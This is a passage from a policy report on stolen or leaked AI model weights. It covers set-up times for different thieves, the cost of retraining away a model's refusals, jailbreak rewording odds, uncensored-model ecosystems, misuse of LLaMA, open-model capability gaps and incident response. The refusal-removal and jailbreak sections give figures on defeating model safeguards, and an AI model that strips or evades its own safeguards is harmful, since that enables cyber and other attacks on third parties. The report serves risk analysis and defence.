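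A later RAND study treats *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, as a strategic asset in their own right. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A thief who only wants to use the model as it is does not need these insights.

Running a model takes a different and more common kind of know-how. korpy had the right machines but couldn't work out why another large model ran slowly on them. A firmware update raised the model's speed from 12.8 to 20.8 tokens a second. korpy credits a forum user with pointing to the firmware, and Claude Opus 4.6 with planning the cluster and tracing the cause. A secretive thief couldn't post logs from a stolen model on a forum, but could still get help from an AI model with most of the same problems.

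RAND was therefore probably right that a capable group can use stolen weights without much else. It called this "eminently feasible", which could mean anything from a day to a few months. How soon the holder gets a first good run depends mostly on know-how. After that, the number of processors determines how much the holder can do each day.

### Estimates for four kinds of holder

The ranges below are judgements, because nobody has measured how long a thief takes to get a stolen model running. They assume the holder has a complete, unencrypted copy of a trillion-weight model, including its tokenizer and configuration, and that the model's design is close to published ones. Time is counted from when the last file arrives. The hobbyist is working alone, and the other three holders want to run at least a hundred agents at once.

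| Holder | First good run | Useful scale | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 3 days to 4 weeks | Out of reach | Memory |
| Criminal group | 3 days to 4 weeks | 2 weeks to 3 months | Skilled people, and renting servers without attracting attention |
| AI company | 1 to 7 days | 1 to 4 weeks | Processors already busy with other work |
| State | 1 day to 2 weeks | 1 week to 3 months | Secrecy and coordination |

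The shortest estimate for a hobbyist assumes that they already own a suitable machine and use a heavily compressed model. After a public leak, others with similar machines could run the model within hours of the first success, as happened in 2023. Someone with an ordinary laptop would have to rent hardware or wait for somebody else to offer the model online.

Criminal groups vary the most. A successful ransomware gang can afford $27,000 a month, but it may have nobody who has ever run a large model on several processors. It also has to rent servers under a false name or take over someone else's cloud account, and either could end the project early.

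An AI company that runs large models already has the engineers, software and processors, so it would need only a few days to run a stolen model if its managers were willing. A state could be equally fast if it had prepared or could hand the files to such a company. An intelligence service that kept the theft secret from its country's AI companies might need months to assemble enough processors and staff.

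An unfamiliar design with no code might add one to four weeks for the hobbyist or the criminal group, and perhaps a few days for the company. A much larger model would be a bigger obstacle. Loading the files of the alleged Anthropic model would take at least 55 H200s, not counting working memory. At the median price, seven servers with eight H200s each would cost about $258 an hour, or $188,000 a month. That rules out almost every hobbyist and would deter many criminal groups, but a state or a large company could easily afford it.

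Intruders go unnoticed for a median of 14 days, according to Mandiant. That is longer than any estimate for an AI company's first run and equal to the longest estimate for a state's. If an AI company or a state took the weights and the developer noticed two weeks after the last file left, the developer should assume that the model was already running.

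## From a running model to harmful use

A stolen model may refuse to help with an attack even once it is running. These trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially disable external filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Sometimes a model's refusals don't cover what the holder of its weights wants to do. On 23 July, a few days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a British and an American government testing body reported on the hosted version in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that break into computers through a software flaw) or from attacking a simulated company network, so anyone who wanted that kind of help had no refusals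 to remove. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

A thief may also take a model before the developer has taught it to refuse anything. This teaching usually happens late in training, so an unfinished copy, like the one burner22 claimed to have posted, would probably refuse few requests or none.

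When a model does refuse, someone with a private copy can keep rewording the request without risking an account ban. Bengio and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 60,000 prompts that made leading models break their developers' rules. If each rewording has an independent 2% chance of working, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success.

### The time and cost of removing refusals

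Someone who has the weights and wants to ask many dangerous questions will find it easier to remove the model's refusals permanently. This already cost less than $200 in 2023, when Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained the largest chat version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, on a single graphics card. The retraining cut the 70-billion-weight model's refusal rate to about 1%.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (*TamperBench*, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried nine kinds of change on each model, with 40 settings for each, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless) to 1 (willing, specific and convincing). They considered only changes that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. All 21 models scored at least 0.74 on harmful requests under the most damaging of these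 changes.

The 10% limit matters because heavier changes sometimes produced models that complied with every request but had lost much of their ability. A thief also has to check for this loss, and the checking may take longer than the retraining.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, consistently undo existing defences. (In each step, the computer adjusts the weights once.) In the paper's own experiments, 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion weights took about 17 hours on two H200s. At that rate, 500 steps would take roughly 51 minutes and cost about $8 at the median rental price for November 2026.

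If the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same retraining would cost about $1,100 for a trillion-weight model. The cost might be several times higher, because retraining can need much more memory than running the model, but it would still be small for anyone who can afford $27,000 a month for a server. A model's size also may not reliably prevent people from removing its refusals. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) report experiments in removing refusals from Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights.

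Someone who can already run a trillion-weight model would probably need between a few hours and a week to remove its refusals. This is a judgement, since the published experiments mostly used much smaller models. Most of the time would go on getting the software to work at that size and checking the result. They could do some of this work before the transfer finished by practising on an open-weight model of similar design.

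### Altered models that anyone can download

After a public leak, only one person has to remove the refusals, because everyone else can download that person's version. Altered versions of some large open-weight models have appeared within days of release.

In 2023, uncensored versions took longer to appear. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a descendant of LLaMA trained to answer without refusing, came out in May, about two months after LLaMA leaked. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 new "uncensored" models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. These figures overstate how often people removed refusals, because the study also counts models that never had any. Its most popular example, with more than 19 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B, which many people must have downloaded for ordinary purposes.

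10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition, covering only models that somebody deliberately altered. It found 3,471 of them on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. People published about 89 a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated the alteration, and about 338 a month afterwards. Altering a model had previously required some knowledge of how language models work internally.

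Other people then compressed these models to fit on ordinary computers and uploaded 8,164 further copies. Three accounts produced 52% of them. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, which had uploaded 936 copies, but versions others made from those copies are still in circulation.

10a Labs cites a 2025 study in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so someone using one may still have to rephrase some requests. The altered models in 10a Labs' data are also mostly small, and about 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights. This makes it harder to judge how soon hobbyists would alter a leaked model too large for most of them to run.

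### Models built to resist retraining

Some researchers try to train refusals so that later retraining cannot easily undo them. Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of a Llama 3 model with such defences, and all five failed. They also cite a review which found that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while the best result from outside testers was several hundred. At the speed above, undoing the refusals would take about an hour rather than a day.

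O'Brien and colleagues had more success by keeping dangerous material out of the training text. They trained several small models from scratch after using software to remove documents containing terms related to biological threats. In one version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

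The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to teach them what they had missed. After 10,000 steps, the models still showed substantial resistance to this training. Retraining can quickly remove a model's refusals because the knowledge is still in its weights, but a filtered model has to learn the subject.

The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so nobody knows how much more training the defence could withstand. Retraining for 10,000 steps costs only about $157 at November 2026 prices. The result is encouraging about the defence's strength against hobbyists, but it is little guide to how the defence would hold up against a state, which could spend thousands of times as much and might have better training data.

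A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence after training largely prevented this, but none of the combinations they tested held up when they both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person probably can too, so the model may not add much. That argument is weaker if the hard part is understanding the documents.

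Filtering training text could be more useful for a closed model than for an open one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train the model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and let only trusted customers use the two together. A thief who took only the weights would then lack the material that made the model dangerous in that field. Some leading developers have mentioned filtering, but as of August 2025 none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

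Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it draws on ordinary programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without cyber-related data while trying to keep its general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version, so it failed twice as often. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so the improvement from one model to the next more than made up for the lost data.

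OpenAI has also used some of these techniques in its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company reported that versions deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. That result applies only to those models, not to a more capable one that the company keeps closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still called the technical protections for open-weight models immature in November 2025.

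### Recorded misuse of LLaMA and its descendants

LLaMA had no trained refusals to remove, so the delay before its first misuse came from other causes. The table gives the earliest known date for each kind of misuse, usually the date someone reported it.

| Misuse | Earliest dated evidence | Delay | Copy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech from a Discord bot | Spring 2023 | Probably a few weeks after the leak | Lawful, according to its maker |
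| Automated dating-app profiles | 6 June 2023 | 96 days after the leak at most | Unknown |
| Sexual chatbots | 26 June 2023 | 116 days after the leak at most | Probably leaked |
| Criminal chatbots | January 2024 | 10 months after the leak at most | Unknown |
| ChatBIT, a Chinese military model | June 2024 | About 11 months after Llama 2 came out | Probably lawful to download |

The Discord bot, nicknamed BasedGPT, ran the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, set it up, and other users prompted it to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is undated but mentions Alpaca, so it appeared no earlier than 13 March 2023. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, the earliest misuse in the table did not depend on the leak. This misuse also did little visible harm, since most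 of the people who saw the hate speech had requested it.

In a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published, the two senators warned of fraud and other abuse, and wrote that people had already used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. The evidence about dating apps is limited to that clause. The senators did not say who had done this, when it began or how many people it deceived.

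On 26 June 2023, The Washington Post reported on sexual chatbots, including Allie, which used LLaMA for sexual role-play that commercial services would have blocked. Allie's maker was anonymous and would have had trouble qualifying for Meta's research programme, so a leaked copy is the more likely source. Much of this role-play is fiction for adults, and people disagree about whether it counts as misuse. Lin and colleagues later found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, and report that people used some uncensored models for sexual role-play involving children, which is clearly misuse. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

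Criminals had alternatives to LLaMA. WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot of 2023, reportedly used GPT-J, which volunteers had published openly two years earlier. In a January 2024 study, Lin and colleagues examined 212 criminal services and identified eight models behind them. Several were hosted models from companies such as OpenAI. Another was Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model fine-tuned from the original LLaMA. This links the original LLaMA to criminal services, but does not show whether anyone involved had used the leaked files.

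By 2025 criminals had more to choose from. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that used altered models, and classified 411 as explicitly malicious. Developers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in altered models, at about the time a popular program for running models at home made them easier to install. This suggests that ease of installation affects how soon models are misused more than the number of models does.

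The Chinese military case is the best documented because the researchers wrote about it themselves. In June 2024, six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese army's leading research academy, published a paper on ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing military intelligence. Reuters brought the work to wide attention on 1 November (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reported that ChatBIT appeared to do well in demonstrations and to outperform comparable models. No public evidence shows that the army has put ChatBIT into service.

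Sources disagree about which model the researchers started from. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a summary of the Reuters story, refers to an earlier 13-billion-weight Llama, which could mean the leaked generation. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2, as does *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. Llama 2 is more likely. Meta had published it for download in July 2023, so the researchers would not have needed a leak. Meta said, however, that the army was not authorised to use it.

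None of these records shows serious harm by someone known to have used the leaked files. Such proof would be hard to get, because the files in llamanon's torrent were identical to those approved users downloaded from Meta, and a chatbot's answers would not reveal where its owner got the weights.

### Malware posing as a leak

The first people to profit from a leak may not need the model. Within 24 hours of the Claude Code leak on 31 March 2026, criminals were offering malware on GitHub under the name of the leaked program. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes pages that promised the leaked source code with extra features unlocked. Some appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak. The download stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and let the criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

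The criminals could move so quickly because they had been running the same operation since at least February, posing as more than 25 software brands, and only had to change the name. Trend Micro found 104 GitHub repositories that used related keywords and were created within a week of the leak, but confirmed malware in only two. It did not say how many people had installed the malware.

A leak of weights would give criminals the same opportunity, whatever the model's size. The malicious archives were between 78 and 167 MB, and a fake installer that promised to fetch the model later could be just as small. For a model of several terabytes, this harm could begin before any stranger had finished downloading the real files. A false report of a leak could lead to the same harm, since victims only have to believe it.

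### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The closest comparison with exact dates is a leak of hacking tools. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, broke into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. On 12 May, 28 days later, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next. It encrypted the files it found and demanded payment. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments.

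Others had used the tools earlier. In May 2017, the security company Proofpoint connected a vulnerable computer to the internet to study WannaCry, but caught Adylkuzz instead, a program that used the same exploit to get into people's computers and generate cryptocurrency for its operators. Few victims would have noticed more than a slow computer. Proofpoint thought Adylkuzz might have begun spreading by 24 April, ten days after the release.

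In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group often linked to China had already used a version of one of the tools in March 2016, 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published the collection. The public learned of this use more than three years after it happened.

A public leak of model weights is like the EternalBlue leak in one important respect. Once anyone could download EternalBlue, the date of the first attack depended on the quickest of a very large number of people, and the original owner could not stop them. People quietly used it to make money before the attack that everyone noticed, and the same could easily happen with a leaked model.

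However, EternalBlue was small, free to run and ready to use, while a large model needs expensive hardware and someone to direct it. The first serious harm from a leaked model might therefore take longer than 28 days. On the other hand, Microsoft had released a fix for EternalBlue on 14 March, a month before the tools became public, and the exploit was useless against any computer that had installed the fix. No update can make a leaked model useless in this way, because after defenders fix one flaw that the model finds, the holder can use it to look for another.

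The 28 days are therefore a fair example of how soon somebody may use a dangerous public tool on a large scale, though they are a poor guide to how long the danger lasts. Defenders also had more than 28 days to protect themselves, because the fix came out 59 days before WannaCry.

### Why the first misuse is hard to date

A company that hosts a model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds. Much of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite on AI in real cyberattacks comes from such companies. When someone runs a leaked model on a private machine, no one else has logs to search. Counting published incidents would therefore make hosted models look more dangerous than leaked ones, even if criminals used both equally.

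Even when investigators find the result of an attack, they can seldom tell which model was used. A phishing email contains no record of the program that generated it, and software for detecting AI-written text has limited success. Developers can train a model to behave in unusual ways that identify it, but according to Bengio and colleagues, making that behavior survive later changes to the model is an unsolved problem.

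Incomplete reporting can put the first recorded case of misuse long after the first actual one. If misuse happens at random, at an average rate of *r* cases a day, and each case has a probability *q* of becoming public and being linked to the model, the average wait is 1/*r* days for the first case and 1/(*rq*) days for the first recorded one. With an average of one case every two days, of which one in 50 is recorded, the first happens after about two days and the first recorded one after about 100. That is close to the 96 days between the LLaMA leak and the senators' letter, but a single case in those 96 days that became public immediately would fit the date of the letter equally well.

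Reports also take time to write. The paper on ChatBIT was public for about five months before Reuters covered it. 10a Labs stopped collecting data in early March 2026 and published its results in September. It looked only at Hugging Face and public GitHub pages, which leaves out private projects and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope.

Some figures probably exaggerate the harm. 10a Labs used a language model to decide which applications were malicious, and no person checked its decisions. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, or seven each on average, so many may have had hardly any users. Advertising an application as a malware generator shows what its author intended, but isn't evidence that anyone used it to make malware.

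A recorded date can show that misuse had begun by then, but not how much earlier it started. If a state steals the weights secretly, there may be no recorded date for years.

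## How much a leak adds to what anyone can already download

The makers of WormGPT could build a criminal chatbot without LLaMA because GPT-J was already free to download. A stolen model also stops giving its holder an advantage once someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, so a leak matters most in the months before that happens.

### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, researchers usually find the date when a closed model first did as well as a given open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, a research institute, has its own index that combines many tests and a separate one for hacking skills, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open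 Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, run their own tests. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. *How far behind are open models* compares results on tests with public and private questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
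|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, partly on private tests | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Results on 17 tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
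| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Raschka's two figures are for the same model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so the gap grew to 93 days. It will keep growing until the next strong release, and how much it shrinks then can vary. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

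Some closed models stay ahead of open-weight models longer than the gap at release suggests. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Kimi K3, published in late July, did not match it. If no other open-weight model matched it before Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fable 5 kept its lead for 148 days, more than twice as long as its successor did.

Epoch AI's estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI averaged the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. The margins of error are several points wide, so Kimi K2.6 probably counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro under this rule, and Gemini 3 Pro is three months newer than GPT-5. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score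 higher, the average gap rose from four months to six.

The choice of tests matters even more. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can end up in its training text. By DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind in spring 2026, while CAISI estimated eight months. V4 Pro scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CAISI's mathematics tests, but it scored 44% on a private programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

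CAISI combines such results in a way that allows it to compare models that took different tests. It assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)), and finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

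Six to eight months is probably a better planning figure than two or three, because a thief wants the model for real work, which is more like a private test than a public one. Developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and a thief who took one would start further ahead.

### Why the gap depends on the skill

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking. AISI also found a four-month gap on short hacking tasks, but a gap of nearly seven months on long attacks against simulated networks. It considers the evidence for the longer gap weaker because it had fewer networks to test on. AISI's earlier tests found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

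How much the gap in months matters depends on how fast models are improving. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead, 2.8 times as long.

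The gap between open and closed models can be much larger on the hardest tasks than an average score suggests. In a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which lets an attacker take it over. The best closed models managed this for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because the test gives credit for earlier steps.

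By September 2026 an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could do this kind of work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 only matched the closed models of about March, just before Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work less reliably. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the firm's best result for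 an open-weight model, but it was behind the leading closed models.

Developers can also deliberately widen the gap in one skill. Moonshot left cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so the model, which is 64 days behind in general ability, may be further behind in hacking.

There is much less evidence about biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers were correct. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. Both scores are too close to the maximum to reveal much of a gap, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can guide somebody through laboratory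 work.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Suppose a thief copies a model on the day it comes out, an open-weight model matches it *g* months later, and the thief needs *u* months to get the stolen copy running. The thief's advantage lasts about *g* − *u* months. If *g* is six months and *u* is half a month, the advantage lasts about five and a half months.

Few thefts would start on release day. If the transfer starts *a* months after the model's release and takes *x* months, the advantage lasts about *g* − *a* − *x* − *u* months. For a model stolen before its release, *a* is negative. The table uses a gap of 4 months for general use and 6.5 for hacking, with set-up times within the ranges estimated earlier for each kind of holder.

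| Example | *g* | *a* | *x* | *u* | Months of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company copies a new model in a day, for general use | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| State copies a two-month-old model in 30 days, for hacking | 6.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Criminal group obtains a month-old model, for general use | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| State needs 200 days to copy a new model, for hacking | 6.5 | 0 | 6.6 | 1 | None |
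| State starts a 30-day transfer two months before release, for hacking | 6.5 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 |

By the time the 200-day transfer finishes, an equally good model is already free to download. Slowing a theft can therefore protect a model's value even if the developer can't stop it completely. The developer can't rely on this if the thief compresses the weights to speed up the transfer, or if open-weight models take longer than expected to catch up.

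A leaked model's advantage also shrinks as free models catch up. At the rate of progress AISI reports, a model six months ahead in hacking can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best free model can, and a model three months ahead can handle tasks 1.6 times as long. In practice the lead shrinks in steps, because the best free model improves only when somebody publishes a better one.

A thief who can train the model further may stay ahead of freely available models for longer. Z.ai's own updates give a rough idea of how much longer. GLM-5.1 came out 55 days after GLM-5 and scored 3.3 points higher on Epoch AI's index, where open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, or four to six months. At that rate, one such update would add about two months to the thief's lead, although the margins of error on the two scores are larger than the gain. Few thieves could do this, because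 improving a leading model's general ability takes researchers, data and far more computing power than running it. Those who could are mostly AI companies and states that work with them. A criminal group might still fine-tune the model for one kind of attack, and keep an advantage there after free models had caught up in general ability.

### How much harm the leak adds

*Marginal risk* is the harm a leak adds to what people could have done anyway. Suppose a criminal group could break into 20 companies a month with a stolen model and 12 with the best free one. If that advantage lasts three months, the leak adds 24 break-ins. If the group would otherwise have had only a search engine, and could break into two companies a month with it, the leak would add 54 over the same period. People who disagree about the danger of leaks often disagree about what attackers would have used instead.

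No public record links serious harm to the leaked LLaMA files, but this is only weak evidence that leaks add little, because much misuse goes unrecorded. LLaMA also lacked the skills that worry people now, such as writing working exploits, so the lack of recorded harm is a poor guide to what would follow the leak of a model that has them.

Today's free models are better evidence for the same view. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques. So someone who wants help with an attack can download a capable model without stealing anything. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to Z.ai's weak safeguards, but CAISI also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved helping to write exploits.

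An attacker can sometimes make up for using a weaker free model by making more attempts. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best closed models. If those rates held and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3 for a 90% chance of success, but only two or three with the best closed models. A real company might notice the failed attempts and block the attacker. More attempts also don't help with tasks the model can't do at all, which may include some of the 41 exploits Kimi K3 failed to finish.

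For tasks like those, a leaked model might have no free substitute. The concern is similar in biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A thief would get the model without most of those safeguards. But the tests did not establish that the models would provide such help, and a stolen model adds little if a novice could get as far with a search engine.

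Early access can also be harmful even if a free model catches up soon afterwards. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. AISI likewise describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. They would have kept any data they stole in the months before GLM-5.3 came out.

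A fix for a software flaw doesn't protect users until it reaches their computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 created working exploits from Firefox fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a model anyone can download to exploit some flaws that defenders have found. They still have to wait for someone else to find the flaw, while the holder of a stronger stolen model might find one that nobody is fixing.

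A leaked model that is somewhat better than open-weight models at everything probably adds little to what anyone can already download, especially if the thief takes months to set it up. But a leak could add a great deal within a few weeks if the model can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can. A developer can judge how much a leak would add by comparing its model with the best open-weight ones on the hardest dangerous tasks, and it can run most of those tests before any leak.

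### Distillation as a slower route

A company can copy some of a closed model's abilities without taking its weights. In *distillation*, it sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Stanford's Alpaca, trained on an OpenAI model's answers, was a small early example.

In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based companies were distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported a suggestion by researchers at the security company Graphistry that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

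If Graphistry was right, distillation can be quick. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, and GLM-5.2 came out 54 days later, on 16 June. But GLM-5.2 was only a partial copy. It scored 42% on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and about half as high as GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. A thief who got GPT-5.5's weights running would have had all of its abilities, probably sooner.

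Distillation may work particularly badly for dangerous skills. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. One plausible reason is that closed models often refuse such requests, so their answers contain few good examples to learn from. A company also can't start distilling until it has a capable model of its own to train and access to the closed one, and the closed model's developer can close the company's accounts partway through.

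Someone with stolen weights can also use them for distillation. They can generate as many answers as their hardware allows, with no account for a provider to ban, and train another model on those answers. That model could keep some of the stolen one's abilities even if the authorities later found and deleted every copy of the stolen weights.

Distillation also affects how long stolen weights stay valuable. If it is one reason open-weight models catch up so quickly, blocking it will keep a developer's model, and any stolen copy, ahead of them for longer.

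## Matching the response to the time left

A developer whose model weights have leaked can try to remove the copies, which works best in the first hours and days. It can also limit the harm they cause, for example by fixing software flaws the model could exploit. This still helps after the copies can no longer be recalled, but it usually takes weeks, so the developer can't wait for removal to fail before starting.

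| When | Measure | Who acts | Use once recall is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Cut the transfer and close links | The developer's on-call engineers | Protects keys and newer models |
| First hours | Save logs and other evidence | The developer | Shows what the thief has |
| First days | Send takedown requests | The developer's lawyers, then hosts | Fewer casual downloads |
| First days | Match uploads against known files | Model platforms | Blocks unaltered copies |
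| First days | Warn other developers and governments | The developer | May prevent the next theft |
| Following weeks | Find and fix flaws, prepare likely targets | The developer, software makers, operators | Reduces harm from every copy |
| Following weeks | Screen customers | Cloud providers | Delays groups that rent hardware |
| Following months | Trace copies | Police and the developer | Identifies leakers and sellers |

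### The first hours

A developer has less time to discuss cutting off a fast transfer than a slow one. At 200 MB/s, the speed of Meta's download link in 2023, a thief gets 720 GB in the hour it might take to wake an executive and hold a meeting. At 5 GB a day, the thief gets about 0.2 GB in the same hour. On-call engineers therefore need standing permission to cut a fast transfer. With a slow one, it may be better to watch for a few hours first, because cutting the connection alerts the intruder, who may have another way in.

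Engineers also have to save the evidence before they clean up. The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models warns that the relevant information is often dispersed and may be overwritten by the time a developer notices an incident (European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Engineers therefore need to stop systems from automatically deleting logs, and copy the memory of affected machines before anyone restarts them. If the weights are on a public site, the developer should ask the host to keep its records of the uploader when it deletes the files.

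If the evidence shows that the thief has only encrypted files, protecting the key helps more than anything the developer could do about the copies.

### The first days

GitHub's takedown rules suit source code better than weights. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, a notice must identify a copyrighted work, and data are generally not copyrightable. It is unclear whether weights qualify. The sender must swear to the claim under penalty of perjury and normally has to list every infringing copy. If a user formally objects, GitHub restores the files within 10 to 14 days unless the developer has gone to court. Objecting would be risky for someone who posted stolen weights, but people who copied them later might object, so the developer needs lawyers ready to sue within ten days.

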